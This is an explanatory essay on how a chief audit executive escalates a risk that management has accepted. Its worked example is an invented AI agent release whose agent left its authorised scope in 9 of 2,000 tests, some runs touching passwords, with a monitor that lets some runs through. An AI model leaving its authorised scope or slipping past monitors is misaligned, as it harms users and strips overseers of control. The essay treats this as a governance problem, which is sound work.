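> Management plans to release the agent tomorrow at 10:00, and the board needs to decide before then whether to allow it. Internal audit has concluded that the release would exceed the board's limit, under which an agent may leave its authorised scope in at most 0.1% of tasks. Martin Keogh, who accepted the risk, disagrees, and discussions with him on 6 and 7 March did not resolve this. In tests the agent left its scope in 9 of 2,000 tasks. At a million tasks a day, that means 4,500 cases, and the limit allows 1,000. A monitor stopped 36 of 40 such cases in trials. If it stops 90% in use, 450 a day will get through, which is within the limit. But forty trials cannot rule out a rate as low as 76%, which would let through about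 1,070 a day. Mr Keogh applies the limit to the 450. Internal audit applies it to the 1,070, because the board's November paper says that the company must show that an agent meets the limit. The decision depends on which reading the board intended. Sixty more trials of the monitor would take two working days. The chief audit executive can join a call at any time today. Mr Keogh has a copy of this memo.

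The memo includes the 450 figure, even though it counts against her. If she left it out, Keogh would mention it in the first minute of the call, and the directors would wonder what else she had omitted. She also avoids words such as "reckless" and "catastrophic" because the directors have to decide between two readings of their own limit, and strong language would make that decision look like a quarrel.

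She puts the decision and the deadline before the background, so that a director who reads only the first paragraph knows the release is tomorrow. She leaves the two runs with the password in the attached record, not the memo. They don't affect whether the release exceeds the limit, and they could draw the discussion away from that question, though they do show what a stray run can involve.

### If the chief executive accepted the risk

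Suppose Keogh was ready to postpone the release on Saturday, but the chief executive, who is also a director, overruled him. The order of the steps doesn't change, so she still has to speak to the chief executive before she goes to the board. Seeking support from the other executives would be pointless, because none of them can reverse his decision.

She should ask for a private conversation, because a chief executive is less likely to back down in front of people who work for him. He might reply that he sits on the board, so the board already knows. But telling him doesn't inform the other directors, and he can't waive a limit the board set. He might also offer to mention the matter in his report to the directors. She can welcome that, but her memo still has to go out on Monday.

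The memo goes to a director who doesn't work for the company, such as the chair of the audit or safety committee. If the chief executive also chairs the board, she should not send it through his office, because his staff may decide when the other directors see it. The record and the memo name the chief executive as the person who accepted the risk, as they would have named Keogh.

If he simply reads the limit differently, she should tell him about the call, send him the memo, and let him argue his case to the committee before the private part begins. If the logs show that he falsely told the directors in February that the agent had passed every test, the call is about possible misconduct, and the IIA's guidance gives her good reason not to tell him in advance. She should then also take legal advice, preferably from a lawyer the committee chooses, since the general counsel usually reports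 to the chief executive.

### If the auditor learns after the release

In this variant, nobody told the auditors about the test results, and the chief audit executive finds them on Friday 19 March. The agent has been in use for ten days and has carried out ten million tasks. The limit allowed 10,000 stray runs in that time. The best estimate is that 4,500 stray runs have got through, and the cautious estimate is about 10,700.

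The executives accept the risk again each day they keep the agent available, so the duty under Standard 11.5 still applies even if they say the decision is in the past. She goes through the same steps faster, and can speak to Strand and Keogh on Friday and to the committee's chair on Saturday. The launch date no longer serves as a deadline, so she should set one, for example by asking the executives to restrict the agent by Friday evening or explain why they won't.

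Real use also provides better evidence than the trials did. The monitor's log isn't enough, because it contains only the runs it stopped. She needs a random sample of all tasks, which her staff or outside specialists then search for stray runs that got through. If the monitor works as well as management says, they would expect to find about nine in a sample of 20,000. The top of the 95% interval would then be about 0.085%, inside the limit. If they find 21, the best estimate is 0.105%, which is over the limit even on management's reading of it. The search will take time, and she shouldn't hold back the memo until it is finished.

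The memo to the directors also has to cover how long the agent may have been over the limit, who approved the release and whether any customer was harmed. The question of harm is for the general counsel, because the company may have to inform customers or a regulator.

She should also explain why she found out so late. If the release team didn't send her the papers, that is a separate finding about the release process. If internal audit told the board in January that the process worked well, she may have to correct that report under Standard 11.4 and send the correction to everyone who received it. If she leaves this out, she will look as if she is blaming the executives to protect herself.

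Auditors should watch for reassuring explanations at this step. "No customer has complained" is weak evidence, since a customer may not notice that an agent opened the wrong folder. An offer to fix the problem in the next version leaves the current one running.

### If a promised fix lapses

Suppose instead that Keogh gave way on Sunday 7 March and moved the release to Tuesday 16 March so that the team could run the 60 extra trials. The chief audit executive rightly treated the matter as resolved for the time being. On Monday 15 March she finds that the engineers have been working on another product and haven't run any of them. The release is still scheduled for the next morning.

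She is back where she was on 7 March, except that her staff have already confirmed the figures and Strand and Keogh have both heard her reasons. She phones Keogh, asks why the team missed the date, as Standard 15.2 requires, and gives him until noon to postpone the release again. If he doesn't, she will send the committee's chair the memo she drafted a week ago, with new dates and one added sentence about the trials he promised.

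The lapse is sometimes less serious than it looks. Suppose the team has run 20 of the 60 trials and the monitor stopped 18, making the total 54 out of 60 including the earlier trials. The rate is still 90%, but the extra trials raise the lower end of the interval to about 79.5%, and the cautious figure falls to roughly 920 a day. The release now meets the limit even on her reading, so she has no ground to escalate it under Standard 11.5, although the team has broken its promise. She should check that the engineers didn't stop at 20 because the result looked good, since a team that can stop whenever it likes will eventually get a favorable result by chance.

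If the 7 March agreement had kept the release off the calendar until internal audit had seen the trial results, it would have prevented the argument on 15 March. Any delay in the trials would then have automatically delayed the launch. Keogh's promise depended instead on somebody remembering the trials during a busy week. A chief audit executive who accepts a promise in place of an immediate fix should ask what will happen on the due date if nobody has done anything. If the release would go ahead anyway, the matter hasn't been resolved.

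## What the board can do, and what is left if it does nothing

By nine on Monday 8 March, the chair of the safety committee has the memo about the agent, which is due to launch the next morning. The IIA leaves the directors to decide how to address the concern with management, and Standard 11.5 doesn't list their options, so they can side with the chief audit executive, with Martin Keogh, the chief operating officer, or with neither. The committee first has to check whether it has the power to decide. Some committees, like OpenAI's, can halt a release themselves, but if the committee can only advise, the chair has to get the whole board on the phone that day.

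### The board's choices

The directors could order a fix. If the team starts the 60 extra trials of the monitor on Tuesday, it will have the results by Wednesday evening, and the agent could launch on Thursday. The order should keep the agent off the market until internal audit has seen the monitor pass.

The board could also allow a release to a tenth of customers, as Paul Strand, who runs the product, suggested. This would need an exception to the limit, which the board can grant, because a smaller release doesn't lower the rate of stray runs. The board could further restrict the agent by keeping it off systems that store passwords, because two of the nine stray runs involved a password.

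An outside expert can help the directors with a question of fact, such as whether the 40 trials resemble what real customers will ask of the agent, but can't tell them what they meant by their own limit. The committee should choose and brief the expert itself, because an expert hired by Keogh will hear Keogh's version of the question. The release also has to wait for the expert's answer, or management will have acted before the directors can use it.

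Finally, the directors may accept the risk. They could decide that the limit always referred to the best estimate, in which case 450 stray runs a day is within it and Keogh was right. Or they could agree that the release exceeds the limit and allow it anyway, perhaps because they value what the company will learn from real use. The minutes should make clear which of these they decided, because the first determines how to read the limit for every later agent, while the second is an exception for this one. The minutes should also give the figures the directors saw, their reasons, any dissent, and what would make them reconsider. For example, the directors could ask internal audit to check a random sample of tasks after ten days, and reconsider if the agent is over the limit even on Keogh's reading.

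Once the board has knowingly accepted a lawful risk, the matter is closed under Standard 11.5, even if the chief audit executive thinks the directors are wrong.

The chair might also reply "noted, thank you" and do nothing. The agent then goes out on Tuesday, and the directors have accepted the risk, just as a manager does by letting a deadline pass. The chief audit executive has met the requirement if the memo reached the board, which is doubtful if one director kept it from the others. The IIA advises taking an ethical concern about the chair to the entire board, and it makes sense to do the same with the memo. She can also return to the board with new facts. For example, if the agent enters another company's system in its first week, that is a different risk from the one the directors ignored.

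### Directors' liability under Delaware law

An escalated report changes the directors' legal position, because they can no longer say they weren't told. The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs what its directors owe it. For many large American companies, including OpenAI's business and Anthropic, that state is Delaware.

The duty to oversee a company goes back to a 1996 ruling about Caremark, a health care business. The law firm Cadwalader's commentary *The Ramifications of the Delaware Court of Chancery's McDonald's Decision* describes it as an obligation to set up and monitor a reporting system, so that the board addresses "red flags" of possible misconduct. Directors can fail by having no system or by ignoring what it reports. The memo helps them by showing that bad news can reach them, but it is also a red flag they now have to address.

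In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder of Blue Bell Creameries alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The suit followed a listeria outbreak in the company's ice cream that killed three people. Managers had reported to the board on "operational issues" and had decided for themselves whether that included food safety. The directors argued that the company had complied with food regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because this compliance didn't show that the board had monitored food safety.

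A commentary on the legal site JD Supra infers from the ruling that courts will expect more effort from the boards of companies whose products could affect public health or safety. A model that can break into computer systems seems to fit that description, though a court would have to agree. If one did, directors would gain nothing by arranging not to hear from their auditors, because they could then be accused of having no oversight system.

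The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company from day to day. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, McDonald's former head of human resources, of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. According to LexPlug's case brief, officers must make a good-faith effort to set up information systems in their own areas, and must address red flags or report them upward. If Keogh had hidden the test results from the directors, he could have faced such a claim. The chief audit executive may owe the same duty if a court counts her as an officer, which would make reporting to the board a legal obligation as well as a professional one.

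#### How high the bar is

Claims of this kind rarely succeed. Shareholders bring them on the company's behalf, so they first have to show why the board shouldn't be left to decide whether to sue. They also have to show bad faith, which roughly means that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. A careless or mistaken response isn't enough. Five weeks after the ruling on Fairhurst, the same court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* explains that the shareholders had criticised what the directors did about the red flags without showing bad faith.

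Boeing's directors won on similar grounds on 13 August 2026. Shareholders had sued after a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, and Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) reports that they alleged dozens of red flags. But the board had already created an aerospace safety committee after two earlier crashes of the same family of aircraft killed hundreds of people (Wachtell Lipton, 2026). Boeing's own lawyers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, take the ruling to mean that directors aren't liable if they reasonably believe they are fulfilling their oversight duties. Another post on that forum, *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, describes the decision as narrower than other recent ones, so a later judge may be less lenient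 with directors.

Two recent claims survived because the directors seemed to have known of a problem and let it continue. In September 2025 the court largely refused to dismiss a suit against the directors of Regions, an American bank that had paid a $191 million settlement over its overdraft fees. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action* reports that the court treated a draft whistleblower complaint by the bank's former deputy general counsel as a red flag. The complaint is similar to an auditor's memo, since both are detailed warnings from a senior person inside the company. But the complaint concerned allegedly illegal fees, while the agent memo concerns a limit the company set for itself.

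The other claim, in January 2026, was against directors and an officer of eXp, a property company, over their response to allegations of sexual misconduct. According to Mondaq's *Court of Chancery Opens the Door for Expanded Caremark Liability*, the court found that a response can be insufficient if it is "nominal, tainted by deliberate heel-dragging" and accompanied by concealment. A board that refers every memo to a working group can't be sure that this counts as a response.

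Both rulings only allowed the claims to continue, and winning at trial is harder. The first trial of a Caremark claim, against the Blue Bell directors, ended in March 2026, thirty years after the Caremark ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called the burden of proving bad faith "seemingly insurmountable", although the directors' testimony about their reporting system had surprised the court.

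In the agent case, directors who question Keogh for an hour and record why they agree with him have little to fear from a shareholder suit, even if the agent later does serious damage. If the chair files the memo unread, a shareholder has a better case. Skadden notes that plaintiffs often build these claims on the company's own books and records, and they might find the unanswered memo there. They would probably still need a violation of law or a grave harm to the company. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) observes that since 2023, claims have gone ahead where boards allegedly ignored signs that the company was "violating the law or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". Wrongly opening a few hundred folders a day is unlikely to meet that standard.

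Even a successful suit would do little for the public, because it comes after the damage and the money goes to the company. The Regions shareholder, for example, wants the directors to repay the $191 million to the bank. If the agent harmed people who were neither customers nor shareholders, they would recover nothing under this branch of the law.

### Legal violations and confidentiality

If the directors read the memo and agree with Keogh, but the chief audit executive still believes that the agent will hurt people, two other IIA rules affect whether she can tell anyone outside the company.

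Standard 1.3 requires auditors who identify a violation of law or regulation to report it to people or bodies with the authority to act, "as specified in laws, regulations, and applicable policies and procedures". The duty therefore applies only if somebody has broken a law or regulation, and the auditor has to consult those other documents to find out whom to tell. If the only relevant document is a company policy that names the general counsel, she complies by telling the general counsel.

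Principle 5 requires auditors to protect information. Under Standard 5.2, they must not disclose confidential information to unauthorised parties "unless there is a legal or professional responsibility to do so". The test results, the memo and the minutes are confidential.

The two rules can conflict. The IIA's list of discreditable behaviour includes both overlooking illegal activities that the organisation tolerates and disclosing confidential information without proper authorisation. If a law requires the company to report an incident to a regulator and names the auditor among those who must report, she can follow both rules. If the company has broken a law that doesn't specify whom she should inform, she could argue that Standard 1.3 gives her the "professional responsibility" that Standard 5.2 asks for. But Standard 1.3 relies on laws and policies to identify the recipient, so the argument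 is circular unless one of them names an outsider.

If the release is dangerous but lawful, there is no violation to report, and Standard 5.2 bars her from disclosing the danger. Resigning probably wouldn't free her to speak, because she learned the facts as an auditor and her contract may bind her after she leaves. She can ask the directors for permission to inform a regulator, and the IIA accepts records of board-approved disclosures as evidence of conformance. But directors who have just sided with management have little reason to agree.

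There is a good argument for this strictness. Managers give auditors access to everything partly because auditors keep it confidential, and they would soon stop if an auditor went to a newspaper each time she lost an argument. The argument is strongest when the company bears the loss. The online shop's shareholders pay for its fraud losses, and their directors have decided to accept them. People outside an AI developer have no directors to represent them, and confidentiality then protects the company from the people it is putting at risk.

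### California's whistleblower rules

Some employees of AI developers can report concerns outside the company under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. The Act prohibits retaliation against those who report catastrophic risks or violations of the Act to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or internal compliance officers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* (2025). A developer can't use a contract or company policy to prevent such a report. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover attorney's fees, according to CalMatters' *SB 53*.

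The Act protects only a "covered employee", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities is clearly covered. A chief audit executive whose plan includes model safety has a reasonable claim, because she assesses how the company handles that risk. Her employer could reply that she assesses only the process, and that the safety team assesses the risk. An auditor who checks only payroll and revenue almost certainly isn't covered. On this wording, someone from an outside firm hired to do the developer's internal audit isn't covered either, because that person isn't the developer's employee.

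A developer could remove most of the doubt by writing into the audit charter that internal audit is responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would cost nothing, and a refusal would be informative. California's older whistleblower law would also help an auditor who falls outside the new definition, because it protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. It would not help if the auditor had no breach to report.

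The Act also covers only certain reports. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as a threat to 50 lives or $1 billion in damage, and an agent that opens the wrong folders falls far below that. She would have a stronger case reporting a violation of the Act, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A release above the 0.1% limit may be a violation she can report, but only if the limit is in the published framework and not just in the board's minutes.

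The Act also protects internal reports. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the law but counts this among its useful features. A memo to the board about a catastrophic risk might itself be a protected report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it. This is less useful to a chief audit executive, because directors who already have a memo with her name on it will guess that she wrote the anonymous report.

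The Act gives her a right to disclose but does not oblige her to. Standard 5.2 makes an exception for a responsibility to disclose and doesn't mention a right, so it is unclear whether the exception covers her. The sensible reading is that the attorney general isn't an "unauthorised party" when a statute protects reports to that office. The IIA hasn't written this down, and an auditor should get her own lawyer's advice before relying on it.

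### Rules that go further

#### German banks

BaFin, the German financial supervisor, sets minimum requirements for how banks manage risk in *MaRisk* (2026). German companies of any size usually have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which oversees it. If a bank's managers don't correct a significant defect within a reasonable time, the head of internal audit must inform the responsible members of the management board in writing. If the defect persists, the whole management board must be told no later than the next quarterly report. That report lists every significant defect still open from earlier quarters, and it also goes to the supervisory board.

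This closes the gap in Standard 11.5 that the online shop's head of payments could use by repeatedly agreeing to new dates. In a German bank, the open defect would go on the list whatever she had promised, and the auditors wouldn't have to conclude that anyone had accepted a risk. A promise made on Sunday would be easier to enforce on Monday if the person who made it knew that the supervisory board would see the result.

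Serious findings against members of the management board follow a faster route. The auditors must tell the management board immediately, and it must immediately inform BaFin, the central bank and the chair of the supervisory board. If the management board fails to report, or doesn't decide on appropriate measures, the auditors must inform the chair themselves. They don't have to tell BaFin, which therefore depends on executives to report serious findings about a colleague. It also isn't clear that a decision like Keogh's would count as a finding "against" him rather than a disagreement about a number.

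Two other rules for German banks would suit an AI developer. A bank must involve internal audit when it prepares and tests a new product, so the auditors hear about it before the launch. Before regular trading in a new product, a bank must also generally hold a test phase, during which it may trade only in manageable volumes. Such a phase would suit Keogh's wish to learn from real use better than a full release would. However, the executives of a German bank approve the audit plan and set the risk appetite, whereas a chief audit executive under the IIA's Standards has the board's backing on both.

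#### Large American banks

In its 2014 guidelines for large banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, also gave the second line a duty to report. Independent risk managers should tell the board about significant cases in which their assessment of a risk differs from the chief executive's, even if nobody has established that the risk exceeds a limit. Under a similar rule at an AI developer, the head of safety testing would write to the directors whenever the chief executive overruled a serious warning, whether or not an auditor had noticed. The directors would receive more reports, including some mistaken ones, but they would have a second source if the chief audit executive kept quiet.

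#### Inspectors general

Inspectors general are the internal watchdogs of American federal agencies. Under *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, an inspector general who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems must report them immediately to the head of the agency. The head then has seven days to pass the report, known as the "seven-day letter", to the responsible committees of Congress, and may add comments but can't withhold it. The main thing missing from Standard 11.5 is a similar requirement to send the report outside the organisation even if its leaders disagree with it.

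Inspectors general send even ordinary recommendations to the congressional committees as well as the head of the agency, and must publish them online within three days unless the law prohibits disclosure. They report suspected federal crimes to the attorney general. Until December 2022, their six-monthly reports also had to cover any significant management decision with which they disagreed. Congress then removed that requirement, though the printed code still includes it, with a note about the removal. The reports must now identify every earlier recommendation that the agency hasn't completed. Congress can therefore see what the agency hasn't done, but inspectors general no longer have to explain which refusals they disagreed with.

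Inspectors general have some protection against the people they report on. The Inspector General Act forbids the head of an agency to stop an audit, and requires a president who removes an inspector general to give Congress the reasons at least 30 days beforehand (text reproduced by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, 2019). In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without that notice, so the protection depends on enforcement.

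### A rule for risks that fall on the public

The seven-day letter is the best model for a danger that falls mainly on people outside the company. The German and American banking rules make it harder for executives to keep bad news from the directors, and an AI developer could adopt both now. But those rules don't help if the directors share management's view. In that case someone who represents the public has to hear about the risk, as Congress does in the federal system. The developer's directors would send the auditor's report to a regulator, with their own comments.

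The federal version would need different rules on timing and publication. If the directors received the memo on Monday 8 March and used all seven days, the regulator would have it on 15 March, six days after the launch. On the cautious estimate, about 6,400 stray runs would have got past the monitor by then. A model that people can copy could not be recalled. The company would have to send the report before the release, or wait for a fixed period after sending it before releasing the model. A public report that a monitor misses one forbidden step in ten, with examples, would help attackers, so the regulator should receive it in confidence.

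The threshold is harder to set. "Particularly serious or flagrant" would probably exclude the agent's case, where the dispute is about which of two estimates to use. A lower threshold would catch it, but the regulator would also receive many reports of disputes that the directors had settled sensibly. Managers would also be more guarded with an auditor whose memos might reach the government, and she needs their candour to find the problem. A reasonable compromise is to require a report only where the possible harm is severe and would fall mostly on people outside the organisation, and the board has either accepted the risk or failed to answer. Most of the chief audit executive's work would stay confidential, and the directors could avoid a report by fixing the problem.

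## Whether chief audit executives speak up

What chief audit executives tell directors is rarely made public, so the evidence on whether they speak up is mostly indirect. It comes from surveys about pressure, an experiment, several sets of interviews, and a legal case in which an American regulator compared what the chief auditor of Wells Fargo knew with what he told the directors.

### Surveys of pressure on auditors

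Patricia Miller, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, and Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed chief audit executives in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), which they wrote for the IIA's research foundation. The survey covered 494 executives, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Nearly 55% had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% had been told not to do audit work in high-risk areas, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015). Nearly a third had been told to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

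The 49% figure is the most worrying one for accepted risks, because an auditor who never examines an area will have few findings about it to take to the board.

These figures show how many auditors received such instructions, but not how they responded. An auditor who refused and went to the directors would answer yes, and so would one who deleted the finding. "At least once" can also mean a single instance in a 30-year career.

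In slides about the study, which also drew on 23 interviews and a focus group, Miller gives examples of what happened next. One chief audit executive ignored an executive and reported an issue to the board, and was then no longer invited to key executive meetings. Another executive gave the chief executive and the board his own version of events before the auditor could present the results, which swayed the conclusion. One chief executive refused, on legal advice, to meet the chief audit executive, to avoid direct knowledge of the problem. That tactic could stall an escalation, so a chief audit executive who faces it should treat the refusal as the chief executive's answer and go to the board.

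A larger survey in the same year, reported in Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure*, drew 14,518 responses from auditors of every rank in 166 countries. About 10,000 people answered a question on whether anyone had directed them to suppress or significantly change a valid finding. Of these, 23% said yes, 65% said never, and 11% preferred not to answer. In China, including Taiwan and Hong Kong, only 9% reported pressure but 26% declined to answer. Rittenberg thinks that a refusal to answer may often be a sign of pressure. If it always were, the global share of respondents who had been pressured would be 34%.

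In the global survey, 29% of chief audit executives reported pressure, about half the North American figure, although he writes that the two surveys corroborate each other. Only 5% declined to answer. Geography doesn't seem to explain the gap, since no region exceeded 31%, although the regional figures include junior auditors, who reported less pressure. A likelier reason is that the North American survey, a short one about office politics, attracted people who had experienced such pressure. Together, the surveys show that such instructions are common, but not whether most chief audit executives have received one.

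Rittenberg also asked where the pressure came from, and respondents could name several sources. Among the chief audit executives who had felt it, 38% named the chief executive, 25% operations managers and 24% the chief financial officer. But 12% named the board and 6% the audit committee, so some were pressed to change a warning by the people who should receive it. Among junior staff the most common source, at 44%, was the internal audit department itself. Rittenberg suggests innocent explanations, such as inexperienced auditors raising trivial points or writing them up badly, though he admits that the data don't settle the question. In either case, a finding can be dropped before the chief audit executive has to decide whether to report it.

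Most of the 278 people who gave a reason for the pressure said that an operational audit would have reflected badly on key managers. A finding about an unsafe product would be of this kind, since it concerns a business decision by senior people. The surveys therefore suggest that an auditor who questions a dangerous release should expect pressure. They can't show whether she would give in, because a threat to people's lives gives her a stronger reason to resist than most findings do, and a major launch gives executives a stronger reason to press her.

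### An experiment on reporting lines

Companies whose internal auditors report to the board differ from others in many respects, so a survey can't easily show whether that reporting line makes auditors franker. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested this by experiment. They had 172 experienced internal auditors assess the risk of fraud, varied how high that risk was, and compared the ratings auditors gave when reporting to the audit committee with those they gave when reporting to management.

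The auditors gave lower risk ratings when they reported to the audit committee. They also saw more personal threat in reporting a high risk to the committee than to management. The profession expects the opposite, since its formal safeguards are based on the idea that a direct line to the board frees auditors to speak. One possible reason is that directors who learn of a serious risk may ask why the auditors didn't find it earlier. Another is that sending a high rating to the board starts an open dispute with managers the auditor sees every day, whereas managers who receive the rating themselves can correct the problem quietly.

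This matters for Standard 11.5 because the auditor assesses the risk before the duty applies. In the invented agent release, a slightly less cautious statistical interval would have put the same test results within the board's limit. A chief audit executive who dreaded calling the committee's chair could choose that interval, perhaps without admitting to herself why, and she would then have nothing to escalate. Softening an assessment this way does the most damage in borderline cases, because a risk ten times the limit would still exceed it even if rated somewhat lower.

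The experiment can show that the reporting line affects ratings, but not how large the effect is at work, because the participants were not writing to their own directors about their own colleagues. It also concerned fraud, and it measured ratings, not decisions to stay silent. The result does not mean that auditors should report to management instead, because a frank rating is of little use if it goes only to the people who accepted the risk.

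### Interviews about loyalty

For *Internal auditors' roles*, Roussy (2013) interviewed 42 experienced internal auditors in Quebec's public administration. They thought their primary role was to serve the organisation and its top manager, and that they had to put that manager ahead of the audit committee. Roussy describes them as helpers and protectors. As protectors, they acted as a "protective shield" and a "keeper of secrets". They had developed what she calls a grey idea of their own independence.

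An auditor who thinks like this can decide not to write up a finding without anyone pressuring her, and she could then truthfully answer "never" in Rittenberg's survey. Surveys of pressure may therefore understate how much the board isn't told.

Roussy and Rodrigue (2018), in *Internal Audit*, studied what chief audit executives tell the audit committee in their yearly account of their work. They interviewed chief audit executives and experienced auditors, and analysed the documents of one organisation. The chief audit executives shaped their accounts to make the auditors, and even more so the management team, look better to the committee. Roussy and Rodrigue conclude that the chief audit executives teamed up with the managers instead of monitoring them. Such an account can mislead without containing a false sentence, for example by listing the audits that went well or describing a stalled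 plan as progress.

*Watchdogs, Helpers or Protectors*, based on interviews with the chief audit executives of 17 Malaysian local authorities, finds that managers' influence did not dominate the auditors' work, although limited money and management capacity undermined that work.

Directors may also not expect a warning. In *Internal audit quality*, a study with 56 interviews in Canadian public bodies, audit committee members saw good internal audit as an "éminence grise", an influential adviser in the background. The auditors thought more like managers, and only the external auditors saw internal audit as a watchdog. If directors want discreet advice and auditors want to help managers, neither group will expect a memo about an executive who has exceeded the board's risk limit.

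Interviews can reveal motives that people are unlikely to tick on a form, and these auditors had little reason to invent an unflattering account of themselves. But the groups were too small to show how common the attitude is, and most of the interviewees worked in public bodies. Someone who keeps a top official's embarrassing secrets might still speak up about a product that could kill, but none of the interview studies tested this.

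### Wells Fargo

The record of what David Julian told his board is much more detailed. He became chief auditor of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, in 2012. *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) sets out the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's (OCC's) case against him. Under pressure to meet sales goals, thousands of employees had opened millions of accounts and moved money without customers' permission, and had lied to customers about which products they could buy separately.

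#### What the auditors knew

Much of what Julian knew came from the bank's investigators. In March 2013 they showed him that breaches of the sales rules were the second most common type of case they handled. He sent the figures to Paul McLinko, the audit executive responsible for the branches, and asked what the auditors were doing about fraud by staff. By August the investigators had cases in every region of the retail bank, most often about customers who hadn't consented. The Los Angeles Times published articles about the problem in October and December. Julian raised the problem in October in the committee of executives that oversaw risk across the company. From 2014 to 2016 the committee's reports almost always listed sales conduct among the bank's five highest risks.

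McLinko received even more detailed warnings and didn't pass all of them on. In January 2013 one of his staff wrote him that the head of investigations still considered sales conduct his main concern and blamed much of it on sales goals. That November the investigators told him they suspected 177 bankers of putting money into accounts to make the accounts look genuine, and that 30 had lost their jobs. McLinko testified that he hadn't read the whole notice and hadn't told Julian about it.

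#### What reached the board

Julian reported to the chair of the board's audit committee, so he had a formal line to the directors. On 28 April 2014 he presented the auditors' yearly assessment of risk management to that committee. It rated the retail bank satisfactory, and neither it nor the next two assessments identified a problem with sales misconduct. In May 2015, shortly after the city attorney of Los Angeles sued the bank, Julian spoke to the board's risk committee. According to handwritten notes of the meeting and a former risk executive's testimony, he said that the auditors had done work on sales practices and found nothing systemic.

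The auditors had done little work that could support this. The OCC found one audit adequate, a 2013 review of the team that oversaw sales conduct. The audits that Julian cited to the committee for 2014 covered telephone and online sales, but the misconduct he knew about was in the branches. A 2015 audit of account opening was supposed to cover sales practices there, but McLinko removed them from its scope that October. Reports to the audit committee in November 2015 and February 2016 still described the audit as covering sales practices. Julian testified that he learned of the change only in March 2016, but the OCC found that he had known since May 2015 that it might happen. Later reports described the audit as a review of account opening and didn't mention the change in scope.

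Also in October 2015, the auditors concluded that the bank's management of this risk needed improvement. A bank examiner testified that this opinion never left the audit department. Julian first reported a "weak" rating to the directors in May 2017, eight months after the scandal broke and after the bank had abolished the sales goals.

#### The charges and the defence

In January 2020 the OCC charged Julian with recklessly unsafe practices and sought a $2 million penalty, which it later raised to $7 million. After a 38-day hearing, the OCC's administrative law judge recommended the $7 million penalty. Michael Hsu, the OCC's acting head, imposed it on 14 January 2025 and issued a cease-and-desist order. He found that Julian had failed to plan audits that would detect the misconduct, failed to escalate it, and left three risk events out of his recommendations on incentive pay for 2016. Hsu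 rejected the judge's recommendation to ban Julian from banking.

Julian's main answer on escalation was that he had told the directors what he needed to, and didn't have to repeat what they already knew or were hearing from others. He argued that constant repetition would bury the important messages. This was a reasonable point, because the directors could read about the misconduct in the newspapers, and the executives' risk committee reported to the board's own risk committee. Hsu replied that the misconduct had gone on for nearly four years, so repetition was necessary, and that nobody could enforce a duty that lapses whenever someone else may have spoken. Hsu had the better argument, because only Julian could tell the directors that his department wasn't testing the branches.

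Julian also argued that the OCC should have judged him by the IIA's standards, and that nobody had rebutted his expert's evidence that he met them. Hsu treated those standards as relevant but only a baseline, and relied mainly on the OCC's stricter rules for large banks and on the bank's audit charter. The case therefore doesn't show what Standard 2600, the IIA's rule at the time, would have required. The charter committed audit to ensuring that risk issues were "escalated and resolved", whereas the IIA leaves resolving a risk to others. A chief audit executive has reason to check her charter for such wording, because it may make her answerable for more than the IIA's standards require.

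In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian accused the OCC of pursuing him to distract from its own failures. The agency had acknowledged in 2017 that it didn't act in time on what it knew about the bank's sales practices. In May 2015 one of its examiners wrote in an email that the problem was management, not audit's coverage, and that the agency was trying to "'pin the tail' on the wrong donkey". The email helps Julian against the charge that he planned too few audits, at least up to that date, but the quoted passage doesn't discuss what he told the directors.

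#### The settlement

Julian appealed to a federal court in Washington, but the case ended before the court ruled. OCC (2025) announced on 25 April that he would pay $100,000, or 1.4% of the original penalty, and accept a personal cease-and-desist order. McLinko settled for $50,000 instead of $1.5 million. The last case, against the retail bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, ended in November 2025 (Reg Report, *Former Wells Banker Wins Reprieve From Order Resulting From Sales Practice Misconduct*, 2025). American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that her original penalty was $10 million and that she settled as arguments in her appeal approached. So no federal appeals court has decided whether the findings against the auditors were right.

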